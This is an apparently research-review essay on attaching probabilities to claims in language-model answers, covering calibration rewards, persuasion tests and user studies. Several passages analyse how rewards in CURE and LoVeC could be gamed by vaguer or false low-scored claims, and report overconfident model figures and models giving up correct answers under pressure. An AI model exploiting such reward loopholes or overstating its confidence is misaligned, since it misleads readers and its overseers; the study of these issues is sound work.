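Fixing an inconsistency between two related claims guarantees a gain only in their total accuracy, so it may not improve the figure a reader cares about. Lowering a claim's probability from 70% to 55%, for example, makes that figure less accurate if the claim is true. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A forecaster can also pass the negation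 and rewording tests by answering 50% to everything, though it would fail the product rule, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

Coherent figures can also be badly wrong. Zhu and Griffiths note that giving a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails is coherent. A model that has learned the *Aida* story could give 90% to the claim that Verdi composed the opera for the canal's opening, 10% to its denial and 85% to the more specific claim that he finished it in time. These figures fit together, but the story is false. In Potash's tests, even when a model's two routes agreed to within 0.1, its direct answers were on average 0.21 to 0.41 log-odds from the truth, depending on the model. If the true probability is 50%, that is an error of 5 to 10 percentage points, and comparing the model's answers with each other would not have revealed it.

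## Does asking for figures change what the model writes?

Suppose a user asks a model the same question about the Suez Canal twice, and the second time also asks for a percentage after each sentence. The second answer leaves out the *Aida* story. The request may have made the model write more cautiously, or earlier training on figures may have taught it to avoid claims it would have given a low percentage. Or the model may have included the story and marked it 70%, and a program may then have deleted every sentence below 80%.

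Calibration tests can't distinguish these cases because they score only the claims in an answer, not the ones the model left out. An answer could have very well-calibrated probabilities and still be worse than the one the model would have written without them.

### Removing the question

To isolate the effect of asking for figures, Zhang and colleagues removed the request and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They did this in their comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities, using 30 models and eight tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. The table gives accuracy, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the average probability that the models' output layers gave to the chosen answer. Base models have had no chatbot training.

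| Models | Accuracy, with request | Accuracy, without | Probability of answer, with request | Probability of answer, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models, first prompt | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.569 | 0.617 |
| Base models, second prompt | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.596 | 0.617 |
| Models tuned to follow instructions | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.875 | 0.881 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The request lowered the base models' token probabilities by two to five percentage points, but it had no significant effect on the tuned models, which are closer to what people use.

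This is reassuring about short answers, but the request could have corrected some answers and spoiled as many others, leaving the averages equal. The researchers had also tried different sample scores in their prompts, using three models and three tasks, and found that the choice of scores affected accuracy. They chose the samples for the main test partly because accuracy was good with them, so a carelessly written request might do more harm.

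A smaller experiment in the same paper leaves open whether asking for confidence scores can improve answers. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 16 times, and the researchers took a vote. Plain voting got 73.1% right. In another version, the model also gave a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer, and weighting the votes by these scores got 78.3% right. The weights may explain the gain, but the plain votes came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the request may have changed the answers themselves. An unweighted vote on the scored answers would have separated the two explanations.

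The main limitation is that a model choosing between fixed options can't leave out a doubtful date, replace it with a decade or add a safe fact about geography, all of which it could do when writing several paragraphs.

### Arguing with a model that has stated its confidence

Asking a model for its confidence may matter more when someone disputes its answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six models out of correct answers to 1,236 yes-or-no questions. The questions covered general facts, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful. Each model faced up to four rounds of arguments for the wrong answer, written by GPT-4o. After each round, the researchers checked outside the conversation whether the model had switched. In one version, the models also gave a confidence score from 0 to 5 with their answers.

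Resistance here means 100% minus the share of questions on which a model started with the right answer and had switched by the fourth round. These are some of the results for the basic arguments, without extra persuasive techniques:

| Model | Questions | Resistance without scores | Resistance with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Hateful posts | 61.1% | 4.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Hateful posts | 88.2% | 62.4% |
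| GPT-4o mini | General facts | 84.0% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Hateful posts | 4.7% | 19.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Medical research | 4.7% | 28.1% |

Averaged over the persuasive techniques, asking for scores lowered resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Huang and colleagues conclude that stating confidence makes models more vulnerable, but the evidence for a general direction is weaker than their conclusion suggests. If each combination were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would occur about 24% of the time. Still, changes as large as 56 points are hard to dismiss, so the request probably affects how some models respond to pressure, in a direction that depends on the model.

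The measure of resistance is also flawed, because a model that gets a question wrong at the start can't switch from right to wrong, so its mistake counts as resistance. If asking for a score makes first answers worse, resistance appears to rise. There is some sign of this in a later experiment in the paper, where the researchers gave six models extra training to resist persuasion. Five of the six gave less accurate first answers when asked for scores. Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.1%, and GPT-4o mini's from 94.2% to 87.0%. The two conditions may have used different questions, so this doesn't overturn the result from 30 models, but it is a reason not to treat that result as settled, even for short answers.

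When a model gave up an answer, its stated confidence had usually fallen round by round, from an average of 4.2 out of 5. Writing down a lower score might make the next concession easier, or the score might only reflect a change already under way. If a reader challenges a true claim marked 70% in a long answer, the model might abandon it more readily than if it had never written the figure. These results come from yes-or-no questions and models from 2024, so the effect on a current model's long answers could be quite different.

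### Confidence ratings and human performance

Psychologists have a similar problem, called reactivity, in which asking people to report on their thinking can change how well they think. Double and Birney (2019) review the evidence in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* and find that performance sometimes improves, sometimes worsens and sometimes stays the same. In one experiment, students who rated their confidence after each item did better on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract pattern puzzles. In another, with older adults, the ratings helped people who were already confident in their reasoning and hurt those who weren't. A study of general knowledge questions, which are closer to the claims in an encyclopedic answer, found no effect.

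In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?* (2019), the same two researchers tested whether the word "confident" was responsible. They gave 102 people twelve of the matrix puzzles and asked for a rating after each one. One group rated how confident they were in their answer. A second group rated how confident they were that two coloured squares, unrelated to the puzzle, were identical. The third group saw the same squares but rated "to what extent" the colours matched.

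The groups' average scores were almost the same, at 7.1, 7.2 and 6.9 out of 12. Everyone had predicted their score before the test, and these predictions were more strongly linked to performance in the two groups that kept seeing the word "confident" than in the third. It made no difference whether the question was about the puzzle or the squares. Double and Birney take this as evidence that the word reminds people of their existing beliefs about their ability, which then help or hinder them.

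A second experiment, with 121 people, asked one group "how likely is it" instead of "how confident are you". The link between predicted and actual scores was not significantly stronger in that group than in the group that rated colours, and the paper concludes that rewording removes the problem. However, the direct comparison between "likely" and "confident" wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't show that the two wordings affect this link differently. The ratings' correlation with correct answers was 0.68 for "confident" and 0.44 for "likely", so the "likely" wording may have produced less informative ratings.

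The human mechanism may not carry over to models, because it depends on a person's lasting beliefs about their own ability. The review also found, across 94 studies, that people who only spoke their thoughts aloud did about as well as those who worked silently, while people who also had to explain their thinking did better. This finding may be more relevant to models. By analogy, a prompt that requires a reason for every low score, like the one from Claude Tips, might change an answer more than a prompt that only asks for a number, because the model can use the extra text when it writes its next claim.

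Experiments on models could also use a control like the squares. Asking for a number after each sentence adds work and interrupts the text, so a fair test needs to compare it with a request that is just as disruptive but unrelated to confidence.

### Honest figures and dull claims

Training a model on the probabilities it states creates an incentive that asking for them in a prompt doesn't. Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities for the claims a model makes, but they don't determine which claims it should make.

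With honest figures, the expected logarithmic loss for a claim with probability p is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The expected log loss is 0.06 for a claim honestly marked 99% and 0.61 for one marked 70%. If an answer consists of a single claim at 99%, adding a claim at 70% raises the average loss from 0.06 to 0.33, even though the new claim is probably true and may be what the reader wanted to know. Training that rewards a low average loss therefore favours leaving it out. As with single answers, an obvious falsehood scores as well as a safe truth, since a claim honestly marked 1% also has an expected loss of 0.06.

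Adding up rewards instead of averaging them creates a different incentive, because the number of claims then matters. The joint reward that Liu and Wang tried for CURE works this way. Each claim earns z + 1 − (z − q)² − ε for an outcome z and a stated figure q, where ε is a fixed cost. If the model reports honestly, so that q = p, the expected reward is

p + 1 − p(1 − p) − ε = 1 + p² − ε.

They set ε at 0.6 to discourage long lists of poor claims. But because of the extra 1 in the formula, a claim that is certainly false still receives a reward of 0.4 if the model gives it a probability of 0%. Their final factuality reward does not depend on the model's stated probabilities. Its expected value is p − ε, where p is the claim's chance of being true, so it is positive only when that chance is above 60%.

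| Probability of the claim | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Joint reward | Factuality reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.40 | −0.59 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.49 | −0.30 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 1.38 | 0.39 |

Every additional claim increases the joint reward, though true claims increase it the most. Raising ε to 1.36 would restore the 60% threshold, since 1 + 0.6² − 1.36 = 0.

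This calculation follows from the formula, but Liu and Wang don't use it to explain the failure of joint training. The model also didn't fill its answers with false claims, since accuracy on their FactBench questions rose from 78.1% to between 82% and 84%. One likely reason is that the loophole only works with low figures, and nearly all of this model's figures were above 90%. A false claim marked 95% loses 0.50. For a model that marks everything 95%, the expected reward per claim is 1.9p − 0.50, so adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim has more than about a 26% chance of being true, which is still a much lower threshold than 60%.

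LoVeC, which adds a score after every sentence, has a similar gap. In the code that Zhang and colleagues published, a completely true sentence that the model scores 10 earns 33.1 points, and a completely false sentence that it scores 0 earns 31.6. A sentence that the fact-checker grades 7 earns 28.6, even if the model also scores it 7. The bonus for accuracy is at most 1.5 points, which is too small to make the mostly correct sentence worth more than the false one.

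The researchers accept some of this by design. They expect the model to give false statements low scores and don't mainly penalize it for writing them. They also list the model's ability to "revise content for better calibration" as an advantage of reinforcement learning. A reader would welcome this if the model replaced false claims with true ones, but not if it replaced useful claims with obvious ones.

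### What the trained models wrote

LoVeC's paragraphs hardly changed in practice. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3-8B on WildHallu:

| Version | Average length in words | Average factuality (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 134.3 | 0.72 |
| Trained on graded examples | 132.3 | 0.73 |
| GRPO | 130.6 | 0.73 |
| DPO | 133.5 | 0.74 |

The GRPO model matters most here because it could have increased its reward by writing easier sentences. The DPO model learned from pairs of paragraphs with identical text, so it had little direct incentive to change the content. The GRPO model's paragraphs were 3% shorter and about as accurate as before, and its vocabulary and sentence meanings stayed about as varied. When the researchers read 100 samples from each method, they found no repetitive or copied text.

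If GRPO had pushed the model heavily towards safe claims, average factuality should have risen by more than 0.01. A push towards obvious falsehoods should have lowered it. A mixture of both could leave the average unchanged, though nothing suggests this happened. The training also penalized the model for drifting far from its original behaviour, which may have kept it from exploiting the reward. But measuring factuality and length could miss a loss of detail. "In the 1860s" is about as long as "in November 1869", and a paragraph can have the same number of words with fewer facts in it. Counting claims, or the relevant facts each paragraph covered, would be more informative.

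CURE's answers changed much more. These are the shares of claims that evidence supported at each stage, starting from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Stage | LongFact questions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.5% | 45.7% |
| Format examples | 85.1% | 51.5% |
| Format reinforcement learning | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| Calibration | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| Factuality | 90.2% | 65.9% |

The largest gain on biographies, 15.5 percentage points, came from the calibration stage, even though its training pairs differed only in the figures and the reasoning about them. The stage that rewarded true claims added just 1.2 points. Liu and Wang conclude that learning to judge claims also helps a model write better ones. This is plausible because the model reasons about its confidence before it writes later claims. But CURE also drops claims marked below 80%, and better figures help it drop the false ones, so some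 of the gain may come from this filtering.

The first row isn't a fair baseline for the effect of figures either. A separate program extracted the original model's claims, while CURE listed its own, and how a text is split into claims affects the share that are true. CURE's training also encouraged long answers. The prompt for its first examples asked for an exhaustive list, ideally with more than 20 claims, and the researchers kept the longest of five attempts that followed the format.

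A model can raise the share of true claims by writing fewer of them, so Liu and Wang also measured recall, the share of relevant true claims that an answer includes. They used a fourth set of questions that comes with reference lists of facts, and report that CURE's recall stayed competitive with the original model's. Setting ε to 0.6 gave the best combination of accuracy and recall. At 1.0, answers became overly cautious and recall fell. This is expected from the formula, because p − 1 is never positive, so no claim can earn a reward and any doubtful claim is penalized.

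### "Two demonstrators" or "several"

A text can have good recall even if its claims have become less specific. CURE's prompt for writing training examples includes a sample answer about the Haymarket Riot of 1886 in Chicago. The day before the riot, police fired on strikers at a factory. The sample assigns 40% to the claim that they killed two demonstrators and 95% to the claim that they killed several. It calls the vaguer claim "much safer and more accurate", and the final text says only that police killed several people.

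"Several" scores better than "two" under every reward in the previous table. Its expected log loss is 0.20, compared with 0.67 for "two", and its factuality reward is 0.35, compared with −0.20. The reader gets a statement that is more likely to be true but no longer gets an estimate of the number of deaths. If a model chooses vaguer wording like this throughout an answer, its accuracy rises even though it has learned nothing more about the subject.

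Inline probabilities could have the opposite effect if nobody filters the text. A model that is unsure of a number would otherwise have to state it too confidently, make it vague or leave it out, but with probabilities it can write that police killed several people (95%), possibly two (40%). Asking for probabilities could therefore lower the share of claims that are true while making the answer more specific and informative.

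A training reward can also encourage more specific text. Band and colleagues' simulated reader has to forecast the answer to a question. Suppose the question is how many people died, and the model's real probabilities are 40% for two and 20% each for three, four and five. If the text gives all four percentages and the reader forecasts with them, the expected logarithmic reward is −1.33. If the text says only "several", and the reader spreads the probability evenly over the four numbers, the reward is −1.39. The difference is small because the model's probabilities are not far from even, but it favours the more specific text.

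Filtering removes true claims as well as false ones, even when the figures are fairly good. Bouchard and colleagues raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90% by discarding half the claims. For every 100 claims, this removed about 23 false ones and 27 true ones, leaving about 45 of the original 72 true claims. That may be acceptable to someone who needs a short, safe summary, but someone looking for leads to check would be better off with the full text and its figures.

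### Testing the request on long answers

Models didn't write long answers in either the test on 30 models or the persuasion study, and the LoVeC and CURE comparisons don't separate the effect of figures from the effect of training. To isolate the effect of the request, researchers could have one model answer 200 questions several times under three prompts. The first would ask for an ordinary long answer. The second would also ask for a percentage after every sentence, and the third would instead ask for an equally disruptive but irrelevant number, such as the sentence's word count. A program would remove the added numbers before anyone judged the text, so the judges couldn't tell which prompt had produced it.

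The judges would count the claims in each answer and check which were true. They would also compare how specific the answers were on the same point, such as whether one gave a day and another only a decade, and count how many facts from a reference list each answer covered. If the difference in accuracy between two answers to the same question had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, 200 questions would be enough to detect an average change of about three points.

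Fewer or vaguer claims with higher accuracy would mean that asking for figures makes the model more cautious. More specific claims with lower accuracy would suggest that the model guesses more freely when it can attach a figure. Researchers could also have the model rate claims from its ordinary answers afterwards. If asking for figures leads the model to drop doubtful claims, the claims it rates low should be missing most often from the answers with percentages. Repeating the experiment with a model trained on figures, and scoring its answers before and after a filter, would show how much the training and the filter each add.

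## How do readers interpret the figures, and do they judge better with them?

Even a well-calibrated figure is no help if readers misunderstand or ignore it. Suppose a long answer about the Suez Canal includes this sentence:

> Work on the canal began in 1859 at the Mediterranean end, took about ten years, cost roughly twice the first estimate and finished under Ismail Pasha (80%).

When a sentence containing five facts is marked 80%, one reader takes the figure as the chance that the whole sentence is true, and moves on. Another takes it as the share of the sentence that is true, and looks for the one wrong fact. A third thinks it measures how good the sources are, and a fourth reads it as a loose expression of confidence, like "fairly sure".

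### 80% of what?

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Augenstein and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, and most of these readings came up. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence would mean the system had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. The study also surveyed 1,000 people, but the survey had no question about what a percentage means, so it can't show how common each reading is. Among respondents, asking the AI for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer.

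The most dangerous interpretation is probably that the model has already double-checked the sentence, because a reader who believes this has no reason to check it. Someone who thinks 80% is the share of facts in the sentence that are true will be too suspicious of a good sentence and waste time.

People disagree about what percentages mean, even ones they have seen for years. *A 30% chance of rain tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. The standard meaning is that it rains on three out of ten days with conditions like tomorrow's. A majority chose this meaning only in New York. People in the European cities most often preferred the reading that it will rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain in 30% of the area, and judged the standard meaning the least appropriate.

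These readings lead to different decisions. If it will rain for 30% of the day, rain is certain and everyone should take an umbrella. Gigerenzer and colleagues blame the confusion on the missing reference class, the set of events the percentage refers to. Listeners have to guess whether 30% refers to days, hours or square kilometres.

The 80% after the canal sentence also lacks a reference class. It could refer to all the sentences this model marks 80%, to its sentences about canals, or to the answers it would give if asked again. A note at the top of the answer could settle this: "Of every 100 sentences this model marks 80%, about 80 are entirely true." But nobody can honestly write that note without a record of which of the model's past sentences were true.

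Unlike a weather forecast, a claim with a figure below 50% asserts something that the figure marks as probably false. A reader who skims "Verdi composed *Aida* for the opening ceremony (30%)" may remember only the statement, and not the 70% chance that it is false.

There is some evidence that people lose track of what an AI is claiming when its wording is hesitant. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions, read an AI message about each, and rated them again. The messages varied in how confident they sounded, using words such as "might" or "clearly". People moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often. This was often because they had misread which side the AI was on, and it was more likely when the message expressed low confidence. The experiment didn't test bare percentages, which might be easier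 or harder to follow than these hedges.

In the same experiment, detailed messages with medium confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident ones also shifted how strongly people held their beliefs, but led fewer people to change sides. Because the researchers set the confidence levels themselves, the experiment shows how people respond to tone. It didn't test whether they benefit from honest uncertainty.

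### Would words be clearer?

Words such as "likely" avoid false precision, but readers understand them even less consistently. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues studied how people interpret the phrases on the likelihood scale of the IPCC, the UN climate panel. They gave members of the public sentences from its reports and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, people placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. In an earlier experiment, people's interpretations also varied with their beliefs about climate change.

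In both studies, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave a numerical range beside the phrase. This supports using words and numbers together, as in "very likely (90% or more)". It also suggests that many readers would take a model's "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the number the model attaches to it.

AI models give words like "likely" slightly different values than people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to rate eleven expressions from 0 to 100, and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people. They matched people almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher numbers. Their values for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96, compared with 85 for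 people, an average difference of roughly five points per word.

The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. The human average is misleading because people tend to split into two groups, one that puts "possible" near zero and one that puts it near 50%. If a model writes "it is possible that Verdi attended", one reader could think his attendance about as likely as not, and another could think it very unlikely.

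Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate request what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers were off by an average of 4.5 points. Llama-3-8B's were off by 27.7, which is worse than answering 50 every time. A strong model therefore loses little accuracy when it translates a probability into words and back, so most of the misunderstanding probably arises when a person reads the words. The test used each phrase by itself, though, and the models might use it differently in a paragraph about a real subject.

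Hedging words can also carry information that a human reader would miss. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a table from psychology research that gives a number for each of 115 phrases, based on an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. They used it to turn the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 into numbers. These numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than guessing in seven of eight tests, but did worse than guessing for GPT-4o on school mathematics.

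The researchers then replaced the human values with values based on how often each model's answers were right when it used a given phrase. With these values, the same phrases identified errors much better, about as well as methods that generate several answers. Readers could in principle learn the values for a model they use often, but they would need a new set for each model.

Numbers may keep more of this information than words do. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared hedges with written percentages. They converted the hedges into scores with a small program trained on human ratings. When they asked GPT-5 mini to hedge where it was unsure, its hedges had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.67 on two sets of factual questions, compared with 0.74 and 0.79 for its percentages. On a third, harder set, both formats scored 0.81. However, the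 hedges were better calibrated than the percentages on the first two sets.

### More confident, but hardly more accurate

A figure can change how much readers trust the AI, how often they agree with it, how often they end up with the right answer, and how often they check. These effects don't always occur together. For example, if readers agree more often with right and wrong answers alike, their accuracy may stay the same.

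No published experiment appears to have put a numerical probability after every sentence of a long answer and tested how readers interpret the figures or whether they judge better with them. The closest experiments put a single figure on a whole answer, percentages on the steps of an argument, or a verbal label on every sentence. Some used figures from a model, and others used figures the researchers made up.

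People tend to trust AI answers too much when no probabilities are attached. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read models' answers with explanations and estimated how likely the answers were to be correct. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers calls the mismatch between what models know and what people think they know the calibration gap. The study also found that people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' own confidence scores were, a difference called the discrimination gap.

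Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. This is the best evidence that readers can judge answers better when the wording reflects the model's confidence. Each phrase applied to a single answer, and the phrases varied with the model's confidence from one answer to the next.

Showing people the models' own percentages worked out much worse in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 1,161 people each answered ten yes-or-no questions and stated the chance that each answer was right, with payments that rewarded honest figures. The questions combined facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, so answering them took some reasoning. Participants could then revise their answers and figures. Before revising, one group saw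 nothing new, another saw an AI's answer, and a third saw the answer along with the AI's stated probability of being correct.

| What participants saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| The AI's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| The AI's answer and its figure | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

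The AI's answers made people more accurate. Adding the figures made people more confident but did not significantly improve their accuracy further. By the end, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 4 points in the first group, 9 in the second and 15 in the third.

The figures came from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, and they were far too high. On these questions GPT-4o was right 68% of the time and gave an average figure of 94%. A short calculation shows how such a figure can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Suppose a reader thinks the answer is yes, with 60% confidence, and GPT-4o answers no. If the two judgements are independent and the reader knows that GPT-4o is right 68% of the time, the odds in favour of yes become

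(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.32 / 0.68) = 0.71,

so the reader should switch to no, with about 59% confidence. A reader who believes the 94% also switches to no, but with 91% confidence. Both are equally likely to be right.

The inflated figure changes the reader's answer only if the reader starts out more certain. A reader who is 80% confident in yes should keep that answer but lower their confidence to 65%. If they believe GPT-4o's 94%, they would switch to no, with 80% confidence. In the experiment, however, people who were fairly confident hardly changed their answers or their confidence. Nearly all the changes came from people who had been unsure, and some of them benefited from the AI's answers.

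Answers that the models marked above 90% were more often right, so the figures were of some use. Seeing those answers raised people's accuracy by 10 points without the figure and 12 or 13 points with it. Seeing answers with lower figures didn't improve accuracy, but it still increased overconfidence, by 13 points without the figure and 16 with it. A figure of 85% from these models should have been a warning, but most people probably found it reassuring. Like Writer B in the earlier example, who put 60% on false claims, the models gave worse answers lower figures, but not low enough for a reader who took them literally to be wary.

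This is evidence only against showing people uncorrected figures. The models date from 2024, and the researchers didn't test what would have happened if GPT-4o's answers had been shown with the accurate figure of 68%.

### Mostly ignored: 85% and 30%

Warren and colleagues tested made-up figures on a much larger sample of 5,151 American AI users. Each user saw one screenshot of a chatbot correctly or incorrectly answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

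Some participants saw only the answer, and some also saw icons for its sources. The rest saw a sign of high or low confidence in one of four forms:

- a label under the answer;
- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- wording in the answer itself, such as "Plant experts agree", along with source icons.

People who saw a high-confidence sign rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low-confidence sign. The form of the sign made no significant difference to this gap. If people had taken 85% and 30% literally, and used 1 for certainly wrong and 5 for certainly right, the gap would have been 2.2 points instead of 0.15. Most people must have given the signs very little weight or not noticed them.

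Readers were hardly better at judging the answers themselves. They also gave right answers an average rating of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so an arbitrary sign of confidence affected ratings as much as whether the answer was true.

The chatbot with percentages got the lowest trust ratings and the one with simple labels got the highest, although the difference was small (0.13 standard deviations). But most of the people interviewed earlier had said they preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. People's preferences can therefore differ from their trust ratings, and neither necessarily shows which format helps them.

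Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the signs no longer affected their trust. Learning that the answer was wrong lowered trust by 1.4 points on a five-point scale. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that it may therefore be safer for chatbots to understate their confidence. That would protect the chatbot's reputation, but figures that are too low also lead readers to check sentences that are correct.

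The experiment can't show whether accurate figures help readers, because the researchers attached 85% and 30% to right and wrong answers alike. Readers therefore lost nothing by ignoring the figures. People who use a chatbot every day might also learn over time how often its answers marked 85% are right, which nobody can learn from one screenshot.

### Marks on words, steps and whole answers

Where a figure goes can matter as well as how high it is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with yes-or-no answers, along with responses written by GPT-4o mini. Half of the responses were right and half were wrong. Participants could follow links in the response or search the web before they answered. They saw one of four versions:

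1. In the plain version, the response had no uncertainty marks.
2. In the whole-answer version, a bar showed a single percentage of uncertainty that the model had written for the response.
3. In the step version, a diagram split the response into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
4. In the word version, a red background was darker where the model's token probabilities were lower, and pointing at a word brought up its exact figure.

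The step version seems to be the closest test so far of inline probabilities on separate claims, but its figures appeared in a diagram and measured uncertainty instead of confidence, and the responses were short.

| | Plain | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Gave the right answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's response (out of 5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
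| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

The word marks significantly increased agreement with the AI but not accuracy. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Agreement may have risen because most words had little or no red, which made the response as a whole look safe. A word's token probability also reflects how predictable the wording is, so a false statement in ordinary language can have very little red.

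With the step version, people agreed with the AI no more often than with the plain version, but they checked less. They searched the web on 25% of questions, down from 34%, and clicked a link on 32%, down from 56%. The size of the drop in clicks is doubtful, because the paper gives rates of only 12% and 20% for the same group when it separates right responses from wrong ones. One participant said they didn't check because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information", much like the interviewee who thought a confident system had already done the checking.

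Less checking isn't necessarily worse, because the figures, or the arguments beside them, may have cut mostly the searches that would only have confirmed a correct response. In the step version, people searched the web 34% of the time when the AI was wrong and 16% when it was right. In the plain version, the two rates didn't differ significantly. But there were only eight questions, so the wrong responses might have happened to be on subjects that people wanted to look up.

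The single figure for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement or overall checking. Like the step version, it made people less confident in their own answers. People in all four groups were right only about two-thirds of the time, so some loss of confidence was probably a good thing.

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a gain or loss of five points. Villavicencio and colleagues used real model outputs and didn't select responses for having good uncertainty figures, so the marks may have given readers little useful information. The three kinds of marks also came from different methods and looked different, so the higher agreement in the word version could be due to the red shading or the token probabilities rather than to marking single words.

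An earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite also had mixed results. Highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. Whether highlighting helps overall depends on how many of the answers are wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Five sentences to check

A reader of a long report usually has to decide where to spend limited time, rather than choose between yes and no. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 18 people to prepare background material for a teammate, using long answers by Qwen3-8B about people, events and scientific subjects. Each person could check only five items per answer.

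Each participant used two versions of the interface, on different answers. One labeled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, called U-Lens, marked smaller pieces of text, such as a date or the link between two statements, and listed them with the most doubtful first. It also explained what might be wrong with each one and suggested how to check it. Both versions estimated support from the model's token probabilities and similar signals, using a formula the researchers had fitted to answers whose claims an AI judge had checked on the web.

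| | Label on every sentence | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on items without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct verdicts on the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The differences in time and wasted checks were significant, but the difference in correct verdicts was not. So U-Lens helped people find errors to check, but it is unclear whether it helped them decide what was true once they had looked.

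The sentence labels are the closest match to inline probabilities in a long text, and people found them hard to use. Several said that the labels marked too many sentences as doubtful and didn't show where to start. One person responded to such a label by asking, "what exactly are you questioning?" Percentages could show which sentence is the most doubtful better than three labels, unless the model wrote 95% after half the sentences, as Qwen3-32B did with film reviews.

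The study had no version without marks, so it can't show whether sentence labels are better than no labels. It also can't separate the effects of the smaller targets, the ranking and the explanations. One participant liked the explanations because they broke a sentence into separate points, such as where someone had worked and for how many firms. In the canal sentence, a reader who sees only "80%" doesn't know whether to look up the date, the cost or the ruler.

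Mei and colleagues also chose answers with a moderate number of errors. In a text with only one or two errors, readers who followed even a very good ranking would mostly check true statements.

### What about the sentences without a figure?

In the U-Lens interviews, some participants admitted that they had read text less carefully where the system had not marked it. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But another, when there was time, spent extra effort looking for problems that the system had missed.

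These comments come from a few people, but they fit an established result about news. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines without a warning. Readers apparently assumed that someone had checked the unmarked headlines too.

An AI answer that gives figures only for its doubtful sentences could mislead readers in the same way. A sentence might have no figure because the model assigned it a high probability, because it was an uncheckable opinion, or because the model omitted the figure by mistake. Putting a figure on every factual sentence would remove most of this ambiguity, and a mark such as "not rated" could cover the rest. But these changes wouldn't protect readers from false claims that the model rates as highly probable. A model that has learned the *Aida* story as fact would put 97%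 after it, or leave it unmarked if only doubtful sentences get figures.
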